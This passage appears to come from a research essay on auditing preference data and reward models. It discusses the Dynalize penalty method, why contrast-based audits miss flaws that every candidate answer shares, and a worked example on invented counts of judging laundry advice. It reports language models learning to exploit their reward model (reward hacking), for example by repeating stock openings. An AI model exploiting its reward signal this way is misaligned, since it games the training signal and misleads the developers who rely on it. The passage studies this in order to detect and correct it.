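The judges in the study by Li and colleagues had a correct version beside the faulty one, whereas the engineering judges did not. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this may not explain the different results. But when a whole pool shares a flaw, the judge has no correct answer for comparison, just as the engineering judges had none. A realistic test would therefore plant the flaw in all four candidates and see whether their ratings fall.

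Planted flaws can be used to measure how well judges catch errors that someone anticipated. They don't show which flaws the pool already has, and correcting a reward model for one list of faults may leave it vulnerable to others. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs targeting known faults to the roughly 30,000 examples used to train a counselling reward model. A language model trained on the reward model's scores still learned to exploit it, mostly in new ways.

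### Why audits by contrast miss shared flaws

Baldo and colleagues' main method, Dynalize, looks for faults while the language model is training. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers, marked as scoring above or below the average for their prompt. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage and describes them as penalties. A judge then checks every new answer for those habits and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each one it finds.

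The method improved scores in both tasks tested. In counselling, training on the reward model alone reached 3.69 on a six-point benchmark, then fell to an average of 3.39 late in training. With the penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 late in training. In creative writing, the late average was 60.8 out of 100 with the penalties and 56.0 without. The penalties also countered repetition. Without them, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic".

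However, the instructions tell the model that proposes penalties to leave out "anything the lower-scored responses do". The stated reason is that the reward model already punishes what low-scoring answers do wrong. That is reasonable for faults found only in low-scoring answers, but if every answer recommends hot water, the low-scoring ones do too, so the instructions exclude a penalty for it.

Adding the penalty by hand wouldn't help either. Training compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average for its group of $G$ answers:

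$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

If all 16 answers in a group have the fault, the penalty lowers every $r_i$ and the average by 0.5, so no $A_i$ changes. This is the same cancellation as in preference pairs, although here each answer gets its own penalty.

Dynalize has an advantage over an audit of a finished dataset because it can catch a habit that is still spreading, while some answers lack it. It does not have this advantage when every answer had the flaw from the start.

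Other audits that compare chosen and rejected answers have a similar limit. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a model's internal features to find concepts that preference labels select for or against in different parts of a dataset. A concept equally present in both kinds of answer would show no effect. A developer with a list of measurable preferences, like the one from Movva and colleagues, still has to notice what is missing from it, and starting with a named property helps.

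### A check on 1,000 prompts

Suppose a dataset builder wants to know whether the comparisons can teach a model not to give laundry advice that damages fabric. The builder picks 1,000 prompts where this could happen, since a random sample of chatbot prompts might include few about laundry. The builder then collects the four candidate answers to each prompt, and someone labels every answer as harmful or sound without seeing which one the judge chose.

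This check has a precedent in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on properties such as how authoritative they sounded, with "similar" as a possible verdict. Here it is better to label each answer separately, because "similar" could mean that both answers are harmful or that neither is. A model can do most of the labelling once it has a clear criterion, but a textile expert should check a sample, including answers that the model labelled sound. Checking the model's verdicts for contradictions can't replace the expert's review, because the model may apply the same misconception consistently.

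The first count is how often the property varies within a candidate set. Here is an invented result:

| Harmful answers in the set | Prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| One | 60 |
| Two | 40 |
| Three | 100 |
| All four | 500 |

Here too, the overall rate of harmful answers is a poor guide to the number of mixed sets. Across all 4,000 answers, 61% are harmful. If the answers were independent, that rate would produce about 840 mixed sets out of 1,000, but only 200 are mixed.

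The second count is how often the judge notices. Suppose the final preference pairs from those 200 mixed sets include 120 with one harmful and one sound answer, and the judge chose the sound answer in 78 of them, or 65%. A judge who ignored the advice would be right about half the time by luck, provided that sound answers weren't better in other ways. If the judge notices the harm with probability $n$ and otherwise guesses, then

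$$0.65 = n + \frac{1-n}{2}, \qquad n = 0.30$$

With 120 pairs, the 65% could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 74%, which puts $n$ between about 0.13 and 0.47.

The judge may also prefer the sound answers for some other reason, such as clearer writing. To find out, the builder can copy 100 sound answers, change only the laundry advice, and show the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge nearly always picks the sound version, it can identify the harm, but other qualities outweigh it in real pairs. If it still does little better than chance, it probably can't identify the advice as harmful.

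The two counts help the builder decide what to fix first. The current data give 78 votes for sound advice and 42 against, a net of 36. A judge that always ranked sound advice above harmful advice would raise the net to 200 without any new answers. Adding a sound answer to each of the 500 all-harmful sets, with the same judge, would raise it only to about 126 if the other rates stayed the same. In this example the judge is the better place to start, even though half the sets contain no sound answer. But a better judge would add no direct evidence on those 500 prompts, which may include the questions the models understand least.

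Even if the builder finds no mixed sets, their true share could be as high as about 0.3%. In a dataset with 150,000 similar prompts, that would be up to 450 mixed sets, so checking more prompts is worthwhile before paying for new answers.
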